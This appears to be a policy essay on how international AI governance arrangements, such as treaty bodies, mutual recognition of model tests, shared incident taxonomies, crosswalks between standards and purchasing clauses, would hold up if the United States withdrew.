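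ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, is an encouraging example of a central body that kept working after a government gave up its formal role. Kerry and colleagues describe how the US government cut its formal tie to ICANN and a new arrangement made the board accountable to the internet's "stakeholders". But ICANN had its own staff, income from domain fees and more than two years to prepare. A government that leaves in anger may give its partners much less time.

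The 15% global minimum tax on companies, agreed at the OECD in 2021, fared worse. The EU and others still apply it because they had written it into their own laws, so IPS Journal goes too far in saying that it unravelled when President Trump withdrew. But those laws did not stop the United States, the largest economy, from later negotiating an exemption for American groups from the tax's main parts.

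This is how the main designs for AI would probably fare if the United States left:

| Design | Money | Staff | Legal force | Who could carry on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty body with inspectors | A large gap if it relied on American funds | Remain, but lose access to most frontier developers | Still binds the other members | The remaining members |
| Guterres's framework | No donors yet | UN staff | None of its own | Governments that had put it into national law |
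| Stronger existing bodies | Gaps in several budgets at once | Several separate secretariats | Mostly none | Whichever bodies are least dependent on Washington |
| Distributed network | Each member pays its own way | No central staff needed | Mostly none | Other governments' testers, if developers cooperate |
| Separate national laws | Each country pays its own regulators | National regulators | Full force at home | The EU and any country with a large enough market |

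A treaty body without access to the United States or China would keep its legal force but lose most of what it was meant to inspect. Brookings reports that the UN's scientific panel puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, which would leave inspectors only about a tenth.

Separate laws have the most legal force because a government can keep enforcing them without anyone's consent. But a small country has little leverage over a foreign developer. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers combine their markets and admit only models that have passed required tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). At the Barbados summit, President Macron made a similar case for the principles of the Paris Call, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety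 Framework* reports. Restricting access this way would give companies a reason to keep following the rules even after their governments withdrew. It would be expensive for the participating countries if developers stayed away, so the approach works only if the combined market is large.

The same test applies to rival bodies. WAICO owes its existence to Chinese diplomacy, so it might not survive China's departure.

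### Accepting one another's tests

Governments can also link their rules without creating a new authority. Under *mutual recognition*, one country's regulator accepts an assessment that an approved body carried out in another, while both countries keep their own laws. In aviation, countries accept one another's certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards set by a central body, ICAO.

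An AI developer could have its model tested once for whether it helps with cyberattacks, then submit the same report in several countries. The EU's AI Act already allows assessors from countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU. No such arrangement appears to exist yet for frontier models. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes steps towards one, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a "regulatory interoperability mechanism".

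Small firms would save the most, since a large developer can afford ten assessments more easily than a start-up can. Poor countries could rely on test reports that they lack the staff to produce. Low-income countries have six computer incident response teams, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to figures Gill cited before the Barbados summit.

Developers may choose the most lenient assessor, and every participating country would then have to accept the result. To prevent this, governments could agree on minimum tests, review one another's assessors and keep the right to reject a report. Negotiating in pairs would be slow, because ten regulators would need 45 agreements. A single agreement on accrediting assessors would be simpler, but someone would have to run it, so even a linked system may need a small central office.

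Politics can also break these links. In 2021 the EU declined to update its recognition agreement with Switzerland for medical devices after wider negotiations failed, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market even though their devices had not become less safe. Recognition would be harder to use as leverage if a regulator could withdraw it only for stated technical reasons and after a notice period.

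### Agreeing on terms

Shared definitions require fewer resources and less trust. If regulators use the same categories for incidents, they can combine reports and notice when the same fault appears in several countries. The OECD already has a taxonomy for AI incidents, and participants in the July discussion at Brookings described efforts to get companies to use it in their Hiroshima reports.

Shared definitions can easily narrow to what all the rules have in common. For example, a definition limited to what California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both cover would leave out thefts of model weights that injure no one. Governments would do better to share categories but set their own thresholds for reporting. Regulators could then compare reports without weakening the stricter rule.

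Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, objects that a few countries and companies decide what counts as a safety problem. A model can pass every frontier test and still do harm as a medical translator in a language no one tested. The objection is sound, and it applies at least as much to a central body as to linked ones. Governments could partly address it by adding local categories to the shared list and paying for tests in more languages. Without money from richer countries, though, the poorest could not afford to test for the categories they add.

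### Keeping crosswalks current

Crosswalks between standards are useful only if someone updates them. Matching every pair of nine instruments would take 36 crosswalks, while using one instrument as a reference text and linking the others to it would take only eight. The second method takes much less work, but it makes everyone depend on whoever controls the reference text.

NIST's AI framework is an obvious candidate for a central reference because it already has several crosswalks to other frameworks. But NIST is a US government agency, and in July 2025 the White House recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Other governments could guard against such changes by linking their rules to a dated edition and deciding for themselves whether to adopt the next one. They would then have to maintain the old crosswalks, which would be manageable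 for the EU but hard for a ministry with two people working on AI. A shared office at the OECD or the UN could maintain them for everyone.

Crosswalks are also the weakest of these links. They help companies reuse evidence, but they give a government or company that wants to leave no reason to stay.

### Writing one norm into several kinds of instrument

Governments can better protect a norm by putting it into laws, standards, company frameworks and purchasing contracts. Testing before release has survived partly for this reason. But each document needs to state the requirement itself. If a law, a contract and a standard all require testing according to the American guidelines, a change to those guidelines alters all three.

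The drawback of many linked bodies is duplication. National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026) reports Guterres's worry that incompatible rules would make it hard for a start-up in New Delhi to expand abroad. Governments can reduce the burden by exempting small developers, as the American state laws mostly do, and by accepting one test report under several sets of rules. But exemptions carry a risk, because a small company can also build a dangerous model.

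Purchasing contracts are especially useful to countries that cannot regulate frontier developers directly. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the summit that being able to shut off an AI system should be a condition of buying it. A developer could refuse that condition because Barbados is a small customer. Caribbean governments would be more likely to secure it if they bought together and put the same clause in every contract.
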